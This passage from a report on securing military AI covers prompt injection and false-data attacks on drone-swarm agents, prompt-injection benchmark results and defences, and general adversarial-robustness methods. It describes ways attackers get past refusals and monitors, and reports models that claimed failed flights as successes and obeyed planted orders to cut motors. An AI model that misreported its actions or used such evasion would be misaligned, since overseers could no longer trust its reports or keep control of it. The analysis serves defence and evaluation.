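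The attack led to three violations: the complete profile, excessive emissions and an unauthorised entry into a sensitive zone. The mission monitor caught all three, while the vehicles' own monitors caught none. Kekatos and colleagues then had the enemy interfere with the reports sent to the mission monitor, and compared this monitor with a simpler central one that takes missing reports to mean that nothing happened.

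| Monitor | No interference | One report lost | One vehicle jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each vehicle | 3 missed | 3 missed | 3 missed |
| Simple central monitor | 3 found | 2 found, 1 missed | 1 found, 2 missed |
| Mission monitor | 3 found | 2 found, 1 "unknown" | 1 found, 2 "unknown" |

The mission monitor can return "unknown" because every report is numbered, so a gap in the numbers reveals a loss. A clock at the mission's base also keeps running when a vehicle's reports stop arriving. With a five-second limit on silence, the system detected jamming after about four seconds and raised roughly one false flag every two missions. A two-second limit produced nearly three false flags per mission.

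The perfect score is weaker evidence for the monitor than it seems. Kekatos and colleagues wrote the rule that the attack breaks, and they acknowledge that the monitor detects such a split by construction once it has the reports. It would miss a harmful plan that no rule describes. One rule checks whether the swarm has covered its sectors, which matters because the simplest thing an enemy could want is for the drones to look elsewhere, but none of the study's four attack objectives tested that rule. The alarm also comes only after the last of the four items has been collected, which may be early enough to stop the transmission but not the collection. An enemy could avoid the alarm altogether by spreading the work over several missions. The study also has the vehicles always report their own actions truthfully, except in one exploratory test.

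It is less clear how often planners follow such a note. Kekatos and colleagues summarise a separate test of seven planners but give no rates. Weaker open models complied. The strongest commercial models refused the undisguised request, but complied when the attacker reworded it or delivered it one innocuous piece at a time.

### Altered sensor reports with no instruction in them

An opponent can also redirect a drone swarm controlled by a language model without planting any instruction. *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (Homaei, Emami and colleagues, 2026) simulates three drones that collect data from 20 ground sensors. The task is civilian but resembles deciding which of several posts to visit next. In each five-second step, a language model reads three numbers for every sensor (how much data is waiting, how much battery is left and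 how weak the radio link is) and sends each drone to one sensor. The paper scores each run by the number of data packets lost, either because a sensor's memory overflowed or because a transmission failed.

The attacker intercepts the numbers on their way to the model and multiplies or divides them by three, so that some sensors falsely look urgent and some urgent ones look idle. Average losses over 30 runs rose from 39.9 packets to 125.0.

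Altering the numbers in a report is a false-data attack, like spoofing a satellite position. It isn't prompt injection, because the report contains no order for the agent to obey. Even a perfect way to mark which text has authority would stop only planted orders, not false numbers. The remedy is again to compare the report with something the attacker doesn't control.

| Condition | Average packets lost |
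|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 39.9 |
| Attack, no defence | 125.0 |
| Attack, safety check only | 93.1 |
| Attack, authentication only | 224.0 |
| Attack, authentication and safety check | 165.5 |
| Attack, authentication and simple back-up scheduler | 89.4 |

The safety check never looks at the reports. It steps in when a sensor has gone more than 18 steps without a visit, and sends a drone to whichever sensor within reach has waited longest. It detected no attack, yet it removed 37.5% of the losses that the attack had added:

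$$\frac{125.0-93.1}{125.0-39.9}\approx 0.375$$

Total losses fell by about a quarter.

Authentication attaches a cryptographic code to each report so that the system can recognise tampering. It caught every altered report and stopped the attacker from choosing where the drones went, but losses were 79% higher than with no defence. The system replaced each rejected report with the last one it had accepted, and because the attack never stopped, the drones relied on increasingly outdated information. A second detector compared the reports with the known positions of drones and sensors and with the record of past visits. Against an attacker who held the authentication key, it raised losses by 74% for the same reason.

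The damage came from the response to detection, not from the detection itself. When repeated rejections instead handed control to a simple scheduler that ignored the current reports, losses fell to 89.4. Homaei and colleagues tested only one small model and one way of replacing a rejected report, so the exact percentages matter less than the mechanism. A headquarters that discards every suspect report and plans from last week's map could fail in the same way.

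### Is natural language fit for commanding machines?

Freestone argues that human language itself makes these agents vulnerable, whatever the particular attack. It developed among people who partly cooperate and partly compete, so it leaves room for ambiguity and deceit, and listeners fill the gaps from shared context. Programming languages work for commanding machines because they have almost no ambiguity and leave nothing to context. Armies already make ordinary language more precise with fixed order formats, code words and the rule that a receiver repeats a message back, because vague orders have caused disasters such as the charge of the Light Brigade. An agent that takes orders in plain language reintroduces the old weaknesses, and it lacks the fear of punishment or loss of face that helps keep people honest. Freestone expects the weaknesses in the language to remain even as the models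 improve.

The paper therefore recommends keeping language models to low-stakes work such as summaries and translation. It also recommends that agents not issue orders, connect directly to command-and-control systems or exchange messages with one another, and that a person approve any output that would lead to action outside the system.

The argument conflates ambiguity with prompt injection. Ambiguous wording may lead an agent to misinterpret its commander's orders. With prompt injection, the agent may correctly interpret an order planted by the enemy and follow it, so a planted order probably works best when it is clear. Making officers fill in structured forms would reduce misinterpretation, but it would do little about planted text while the agent still reads captured documents in ordinary prose.

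The best defence is to enforce safety outside the model, because nobody can fully trust the model itself. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) let language models fly drones through a server that treats the model as an untrusted commander and checks every command against fixed rules before it reaches the aircraft. In 110 simulated trials, they ordered models to fly to a point far outside the permitted zone. The models declined 48 times. In the other 62 trials, the server's geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross, blocked the command, and no aircraft left the zone. With a similar server that had no geofence, the aircraft left the zone in 9 of 30 trials.

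One safeguard failed because it relied on the model to confirm its own commands. Before a dangerous command such as cutting the motors, the server sent the model a confirmation request with a one-time code to return. When a planted instruction told the models to cut the motors, one model with its reasoning mode switched off returned the code and cut them in all ten of its trials. The simulated aircraft was on the ground each time. With reasoning switched on, the same model always refused. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that confirmation has to go through a channel the model can neither read nor write, such as a button that a person presses.

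Their results also weaken one of Freestone's remedies, having the agent explain its plan back to the user. Of 124 failed flights, the models reported 62 as successes. An agent's account of its actions helps catch misunderstandings, but it is poor evidence when someone else may be directing the agent.

The reply succeeds for limits that people can write down in advance. Plain language can express what the commander wants, while fixed rules limit what the machine may do. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result without any attacker. Six models were unreliable even at simple swarm tasks until the researchers added planning tools and checks during the flight. A ban on all agents that control vehicles therefore looks too strict for a task such as surveying a fixed area.

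The reply is much weaker when applied to target selection. A geofence can keep a drone out of a village, but it can't identify which of two trucks inside the permitted zone is the right target. If a planted note moves a strike from one plausible target to another, every command may still pass every check. Freestone's case for keeping agents out of the chain of command is still strong here.

It may even be too lenient about reading. Freestone accepts an agent that sorts information into important and unimportant, on the grounds that the worst it can do is overlook something or exaggerate it. That risk is tolerable in an office, but an enemy who wants an intelligence section to overlook a depot can succeed through that error alone.

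## How well language-model agents resist planted instructions

The latest commercial models rarely obey a planted instruction on the first attempt, but an attacker who can try many times and adapt still often succeeds.

### Results from the latest models

AI developers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. None of the 13 leading models withstood them all. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), so the benchmark is not fully independent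 of the companies whose models it tests.

Gray Swan kept about 1,800 attacks that each worked on several models. They are meant to make an agent do something drastic, such as steal private data, destroy files or send money. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. The Claude and Gemini figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, and the other two from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

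| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Anthropic tested without its filters against prompt injection, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on. Most models from other developers in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time in that setting, 0.3% of the time in coding and never when it used other software tools.

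Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon appears hard to attack. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark with a successful attack on that model, though the company sells AI security and has an interest in finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has also replaced Fable 5.1 since September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Astra did better on OpenAI's own test, where it resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would give about 3% over 15 independent attempts, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI generates its test attacks with GPT-Red, an attacking program it also uses in training, so Astra was trained against that style of attack.

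Resistance has not improved with every release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for giving a reassuring headline to results in which Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking prompt injection. The analysis also found similar setbacks reported in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

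$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attack succeeds in 1% of attempts, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. At a 0.1% success rate, it takes 1,000 attempts to reach the same probability. Each search that returns the planted passage to the model is another attempt, so a single captured file in a busy database could account for hundreds.

But these attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 1% is an average over a hundred headquarters, one of which always obeys and 99 of which never do. The chance that at least one of a hundred attempts against a randomly chosen headquarters succeeds would then be 1%, not 63%. Anthropic's results show some clustering. In a test where Claude Opus 5 operated a computer, it obeyed the attacker in 5 of 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If the risk had been equal in every scenario, the five successes would have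 been spread across about four of them.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a screen. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, so in some scenarios every attempt failed. If the attempts had been independent, 30 would have made success almost certain. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

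Evaluations should therefore report both the success rate per attack attempt and the share of tasks in which at least one attempt succeeded. A headquarters could use the results behind the second figure to find the tasks it should not give to an agent.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many researchers test agents with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates office work such as banking, travel booking and messaging. In each case, the agent gets a task from a user, and the material it must read to do the task contains text planted by an attacker. A program then checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Both measurements are important because an agent could resist every attack by refusing all work, but it would be useless.

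Tests of defences against prompt injection are weak in their choice of attack text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, surveyed 37 papers on attacks and found that 14 searched for effective text automatically. Researchers still mostly tested defences against handwritten templates. A defence can do well on such a test by learning the templates, much as the patch detector described earlier found familiar camouflage patches almost perfectly but missed unfamiliar ones.

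In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate depended heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an attacking program called Shade on 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then ran it against newer Claude models in the same scenarios. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Each version got 200 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success.

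| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.7% of attempts in one test and 90.9% in another, where the only change was a stronger attacker. Anthropic reasonably calls the second test highly permissive, because a real attacker doesn't know the exact task in advance and risks detection with every attempt. The 90.9% is therefore not a forecast, but the 2.7% also depends on the attacker as well as the model.

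Attackers can also adapt with far fewer attempts. In *Agent Against Agent*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps a library of strategies from past attacks, picks the most relevant ones for a new case and revises the planted text after each failure. It needed only about ten queries per case and no further training on the new target. Tested on AgentDojo against three 2025 models, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 30 test cases, the last figure could be off by about 17 points in either direction.

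Defences added to a model have done no better against such attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Training models to rank instructions

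Developers train models to give the most weight to the developer's standing instructions, then to the user's request, and to treat text from documents and tools only as information. This training adds little or no delay when the model runs, but it can make the model less useful when the user wants it to follow directions in a document, such as the setup steps in a manual.

Training has clearly helped. In one OpenAI test, agents came across a simulated message board filled with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke agents into following these instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of trials, and Astra in none.

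However, the ranking is a learned tendency, so it does not guarantee resistance. It also works better against attacks from users than against instructions planted in documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer, but on 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks may succeed more often because a planted instruction can look like part of the task.

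### Filtering what goes in and out

A filter is a separate program, often a model itself, that looks for planted instructions before the agent acts on them. Anthropic pairs this kind of filter with a second one that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. In 110 simulated browsing tasks with ten attempts each, Fable 5.1 obeyed the attacker 29 times without the filters and never with them. However, the test used a fixed set of attacks that people had developed against an older model.

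Against the stronger version of Shade, the incoming filter cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36. The filter mostly increased the number of attempts the attacker needed. Filters also require extra computing, and every false alarm keeps a harmless document from the agent.

Filters can interfere with each other too. Another Anthropic filter detects dangerous cybersecurity requests and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, it passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood the other attacks, because the filter sorted requests by content and may have left it the milder ones. A military buyer would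 still want to know which model answers when a filter is triggered, since hostile material may trigger it often.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a defense that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, does not try to make the model itself resist planted instructions. Suppose an officer asks an agent to send a drone to photograph the bridge named in the latest patrol report.

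1. One model sees only the officer's request. It writes a short program that opens the latest report, extracts the name of the bridge, looks up the coordinates and tasks the drone.
2. A second model reads the report. It has no tools and can only return a value for the program to use, in this case the name of a bridge.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. Before every action it checks written rules, for instance that a location from a captured document needs an officer's approval.

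CaMeL fixes the steps before either model sees the report, so a planted order to delete a file or call off the flight has no effect. This guarantee holds however the enemy words the text. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with that guarantee, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

CaMeL's guarantee covers the steps the agent takes, but not whether the values it uses are true. The report can still name the wrong bridge, and a summary can repeat whatever the enemy wants the officer to believe. CaMeL also works poorly when the right next step depends on what the text contains. An agent ordered to read the patrol reports and investigate whatever looks most urgent has to let the reports influence its actions.

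Wang, Li and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and argue that benchmarks mostly leave them out, which makes defences that ignore the context look better than they are. They built a benchmark with five kinds of these tasks and tested eight defences on it. None combined strong, explainable security with usefulness and speed. Defences that controlled the agent's actions needed up to three times the resources to run, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work. Those that only filtered text needed few resources but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

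### What changes on a military network

A closed network removes many of the routes used in these tests, because strangers can't email the agent and it doesn't browse the open web. It also deprives the attacker of the feedback that an adaptive attack needs. The system that Wang, Yin and colleagues built received feedback after each query on whether it had succeeded. An enemy who plants instructions on a laptop and leaves it in a trench may never find out whether they worked.

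An enemy can, however, practise attacks elsewhere, because armed forces are buying commercial models that anyone can rent and attacks often carry over from one model to another. The 29 successes against Fable 5.1 in the browsing tasks came from attacks that people had developed on Claude Opus 4.7. A closed network may also run models that are a year or two behind the latest ones. If so, the results for the 2025 models are a better guide than the 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

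Vetting sources helps with logistics or personnel work, where nearly all the text comes from an army's own staff, but outside text can still arrive by unexpected routes. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) traced how a customer's note passed into the error message of a software test and then into the prompt of an agent that sorted such errors. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs.

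Vetting is of limited use in intelligence work, where analysts read captured papers and intercepted messages because the enemy wrote them. Blocking untrusted sources would leave the agent with nothing to do. A filter that removes anything resembling an order would be almost as bad, since enemy orders are among the most valuable things an analyst can find.

The benchmarks may also overstate how well models would resist a military attacker. Most of Gray Swan's attackers want something that a well-trained model has other reasons to refuse, such as leaking private files. None of the published rates measures resistance to a routine-looking instruction, such as leaving a depot off a list.

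### Approving what the agent reports

Requiring a person's approval adds little protection if the person sees only the agent's own summary, because the planted text that changed the plan can also change the summary. Gray Swan's competition required attackers to hijack the agent while keeping the user unaware. Agents also give false accounts without an attack. In the drone trials described earlier, models reported half of their failed flights as successes.

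Letting the agent decide when to ask for approval has a similar weakness, because an agent under an enemy's influence might not ask. OpenAI gives its agents a policy that lists actions needing the user's approval. In simulated office work, the policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. These tasks were difficult because of ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the results are weak evidence about hijacking.

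An officer's approval is a better safeguard when ordinary software, rather than the model, prepares what the officer sees. The software could show the exact command to be sent to the drone and every captured document used in the plan. It could also have the agent redraft the plan without those documents, then mark the differences between the two versions. Some differences would be legitimate, since the documents are meant to inform the plan, but the officer would at least know which road had been left out and why.

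Keeping reviewers attentive is a harder problem. If one plan in a thousand is bad and an officer reviews 50 a day, the officer will see a bad one every 20 days on average, after approving about a thousand good ones.

### Fixing the flaw or containing it

In *Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)*, published in December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection, the attack on databases through web forms described earlier. The reason it gives is that a language model does not separate instructions from data. The NCSC calls the models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do. It suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

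The laboratories accept much of this. OpenAI wrote in the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, would probably never be fully solved. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that the company now treats it as a form of social engineering, which organisations manage by restricting what any one employee can do. The laboratories differ from the NCSC on how far they expect training and layers of filters to reduce the risk. They can point to results on Gray Swan's benchmark, where OpenAI's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5% between one model and the next.

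That may well be enough for an ordinary business. An attacker who gets through once in a thousand attempts will usually look for an easier target, and a bank can reverse a payment. An army faces an opponent who wants to defeat that specific army and has years to prepare. The falling rates also describe only known attackers, as Opus 5's jump from 2.7% to 90.9% shows. The present evidence supports the NCSC's view of training and filters, neither of which has produced a guarantee. CaMeL shows that designers can get one for some tasks by changing the system around the model.

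In Mikhalev's test, the limits on the agent held even though one model almost always obeyed the planted note. They could hold because an agent needs very few permissions to sort software errors. An agent that reads captured documents and decides where drones should look next needs the power to direct the drones, which is the power the enemy wants to misuse.

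## General defences: detecting unfamiliar input, hardened training, proofs and adversarial testing

Some defences work much the same way for pictures, radio signals and positions. Software can flag input unlike the training data, and developers can train a model on attacks or prove that small changes to the input will not alter its answer. An army can also compare readings from independent sensors and have its own people attack the system before an enemy does.

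### Scoring unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest version reuses the model's own confidence. If $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$, the score is

$$u_{\text{conf}}(x)=1-\max_k p_k(x)$$

This method can fail because the probabilities must add up to 1 over the model's classes. A classifier whose only classes are trucks and tanks must divide all the probability between them, even when the image shows a combine harvester. If the model strongly associates large wheels with trucks, it may give "truck" a probability of 0.99, and the harvester passes as familiar.

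A distance score looks inside the network. It takes the numbers $z$ from one of the later layers and measures how far they lie from the average $\mu_k$ of the nearest class:

$$u_{\text{dist}}(x)=\min_k\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)}$$

$\Sigma$ describes how much these numbers normally vary, so a difference counts for more in a feature that varies little. Suppose one feature measures paint contrast, and averages 3 for trucks in the training data with a standard deviation of 0.5. A striped truck that scores 6 on contrast but is otherwise typical is six standard deviations from the average, so a threshold of 3 would flag it.

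Density scores come from a second model, which estimates how probable each input is. They can miss unfamiliar input, because simple, smooth images can score as very probable even if the model has never seen anything like them. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs themselves.

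Whichever score the detector uses, the threshold has to let ordinary variation through. If it passes 95% of ordinary objects, a drone that examines 2,000 ordinary objects on a flight will still flag about 100.

An attacker who knows the score can include it in the computation. Let $s$ be the target detector's confidence that it sees a truck, $u$ the unfamiliarity score and $\tau$ the threshold. The attacker then looks for

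$$\min_{x'\in A(x)}\; s(x')+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;u(x')-\tau\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. That term falls to zero as soon as the input looks familiar enough, and the attacker can put all remaining effort into hiding the truck. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner attacked ten published detection methods this way and defeated all of them.

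They could edit every pixel, though. Someone with a paintbrush has far fewer options and may not find a pattern that hides the truck and that the second detector also classes as ordinary. Nobody seems to have optimised the stripes on Russian trucks against any model, so a distance score would probably flag them.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between crude and computed attacks on recorded voices. Their model recognised Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. Faint computed static lowered this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. Cutting the rate by only 10%, which listeners don't notice, seriously reduced accuracy. When the team plotted the clips by their main statistical features, the crudely altered clips formed separate groups, while the computed ones were much harder to pick out. A detector of unfamiliar input might therefore catch the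 more harmful attacks here. The comparison is a little unfair because the team had aimed the computed attack at a transcription model, not at the one that recognised speakers.

### What to do with a strange truck

Flagging an input doesn't settle what the system should do next. Suppose a drone's software recognises 30 of every 100 striped trucks, and its designers add an out-of-distribution detector that flags 90% of striped trucks. If the drone ignores everything flagged, and the flags fall equally on trucks it would have recognised and trucks it would have missed, it now attacks 3 of every 100 instead of 30, so the stripes protect more trucks even though the detector works as intended.

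Refusing to fire is still right in some places. On a road that civilians use, the worst result of holding back from an unrecognised vehicle is a missed truck, while a wrong strike kills people. In air defence, neither choice is safe, because ignoring a strange object flying towards a city may let a drone through, and firing at everything strange may bring down a friendly aircraft.

A better response is to send the flagged object to a person or to another sensor. That takes a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming, and someone with time to look. A drone sent out without an operator has neither, so its designers have to decide before launch which type of error to accept.

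### Training on attacks

Adversarial training tries to remove the errors instead of flagging them. Developers choose the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the worst-case loss defined earlier:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of training examples, a program first searches $A(x)$ for the changes that most increase the current model's error. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the right answer despite those changes. A seven-step search makes each round of training need about eight times as much computing as usual.

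Madry and colleagues made this the standard method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They trained the same kind of network three ways on small photographs in ten classes, and let an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 256. The table gives the percentage of test photographs each network labelled correctly.

| Trained on | No attack | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
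|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| One-step attacks | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Many-step attacks | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network in the last row lost about eight points of ordinary accuracy, and attackers still fooled it more than half the time. As with the hardened model that Gilmer and colleagues discuss, this pays off only if attacks are frequent enough. If a share $q$ of all inputs are many-step attacks, the hardened network makes fewer errors than the ordinary one only when

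$$42.3\,q>7.9\,(1-q)$$

which means when $q$ is above roughly 16%. An army that expects stripes on one truck in fifty would do better with the ordinary network, at least until the enemy paints the rest.

The middle row is more worrying because a network trained on one-step attacks was nearly perfect against them but got every image wrong under a many-step attack within the same limits. It had learned to cope with one way of computing changes, so a tester who tried only that way would have rated it highly.

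Training on faint changes to every pixel did not prepare the digit classifier described earlier for a line drawn across the digit, which fell outside the limits used in training. Developers could add lines, paint, mud and netting to $A(x)$, but each addition makes the search harder and can further reduce ordinary accuracy, and the enemy can still try something the developers left out. Adversarial training is still worth using where an army can list the likely attacks and simulate them well.

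Zhang and colleagues used their image classifier to test two defences that rely on secrecy. In the first, developers split the training data into three parts, train a model on each, and keep two models in reserve in case an enemy steals the one in use. Against an attacker who knew nothing about them, these models were right only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. Keeping models in reserve therefore makes sense only if theft is likely. The second defence, shuffling the pixels in a secret order, made attacks much less effective but also reduced the model's accuracy on clean images by 20%.

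### A proof with a radius

Testing can only show that particular attacks fail. Randomised smoothing gives a proof that covers every change to the input up to a certain size, including ones nobody has thought of. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method a rigorous basis.

The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common answer becomes the final answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning class comes up with probability at least $p$ (where $p$ is above one half), no change smaller than

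$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The proof works because a small shift of the image barely changes the set of noisy copies, so it can't move many votes.

With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The radius is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which each run from 0 to 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image 224 pixels square, each value can change by 0.003, which is less than one step on a 256-level brightness scale. Turning a single black pixel white changes three values by 1, a distance of $\sqrt3$, or 1.73, which takes the image outside the certified region.

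A repainted truck is far outside it. If the truck fills 5,000 pixels and white stripes change half of them by 0.6 in each of the three colours, the length of the change is

$$0.6\times\sqrt{2{,}500\times3}\approx52$$

or about 45 times the radius. More noise would widen the radius, but noise also hides the truck. Cohen and colleagues' best-known result, on photographs in 1,000 classes, was a classifier that was both correct and provably stable on 49% of test images, for a radius of 0.5.

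Computing time also limits the radius, because the software has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, it can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.993, which caps the radius at 1.23. With 100,000 copies the cap rises to 1.9, but a drone diving on a truck does not have time to process even 1,000.

A less obvious gap is that the proof guarantees a stable answer but not a correct one. If a classifier mistakes a striped truck for a shed on 99% of noisy copies, the formula certifies "shed" with the same radius of 1.16, because it does not use the true label.

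Proofs can cover other kinds of change if someone can describe the change precisely. Levine and Feizi (2020) did this for patches by running a classifier on one narrow vertical band of the image at a time and counting the votes over all the bands. If an image has 224 columns and a 20-column band starts at each of them, a patch 30 columns wide can touch at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 bands. At worst it moves 49 votes from the right class to the runner-up, which closes a gap of 98, so a lead of 110 votes is safe from any such patch anywhere in the image. This guarantee is useful against a sticker on a roof, but it doesn't apply to paint over a whole vehicle, which touches every band in which the vehicle appears.

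### Two sensors and one cause

Adding a second kind of sensor can help protect a system even if its designers don't know how an attack works. If an enemy has a 30% chance of deceiving a camera and a 30% chance of deceiving a radar, and the two events are independent, the chance of deceiving both is 9%. Zhang and colleagues consider this one of the best defences available because each attack they studied works on only one kind of sensor. A printed patch that deceives a camera has no effect on a radar or a radio receiver.

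The 9% holds only if the system reports a truck when either sensor finds one. Other rules give very different results. The table assumes that each sensor misses a disguised truck 30% of the time, raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless objects, and errs independently of the others.

| The system reports a truck when | Trucks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| its only sensor finds one | 30% | 5% |
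| either of two sensors finds one | 9% | 9.8% |
| both of two sensors find one | 51% | 0.3% |
| two of three sensors find one | 21.6% | 0.7% |

Requiring two sensors to agree before a strike makes it easier to hide a truck, because the enemy needs to deceive only one of them. Accepting a report from either sensor makes decoys more effective for the same reason. If the software only counts votes, adding a second sensor therefore reduces either missed targets or false alarms but increases the other. With three sensors, a two-out-of-three vote produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single sensor, as long as the sensors err independently.

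Independence is hard to get. Suppose that in 20% of cases the enemy uses smoke that blocks both visible light and infrared, and that in the other 80% a colour camera and a thermal camera each fail independently 12.5% of the time. Each camera still fails 30% of the time overall, but the chance that both fail is

$$0.2+0.8\times0.125^2\approx0.21$$

so the second camera has removed less than a third of the failures instead of more than two thirds. If the smoke accounted for all the failures, both cameras would fail 30% of the time and the second would add nothing.

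Sensors can also fail together for less obvious reasons than smoke. Two cameras that run the same detector have the same blind spots, and so, to a lesser degree, do two detectors trained on the same footage. An enemy who has compromised the computer that combines the reports can defeat every sensor at once. The TNO overlays lost most of their effect when the team moved them from visible light to infrared, which suggests that those two channels fail fairly independently against an enemy who targets only one. An enemy who captures a drone and finds its thermal camera can start designing against infrared too.

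### From GARD to SABER

Most of these weaknesses came to light when someone attacked a defence harder than its designers had. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to make such attacks routine through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which began in 2020. Its best-known products are Armory, a virtual testbed that puts defences through the same attacks under the same conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library started by IBM that collects published attacks and defences. Researchers also assembled APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. In 2024 DARPA handed GARD's results to the Pentagon office in charge of AI. GARD made it much easier to test whether a defence works, but it did not produce an effective general defence.

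Its successor, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), turns from models to whole military systems. DARPA says researchers have usually tested attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that the security risks of AI systems in the field "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says nobody has a well-developed way to assess the systems already in use. DARPA reports that he is most concerned about enemies who combine methods, for instance by breaking into a network and also altering what a camera sees.

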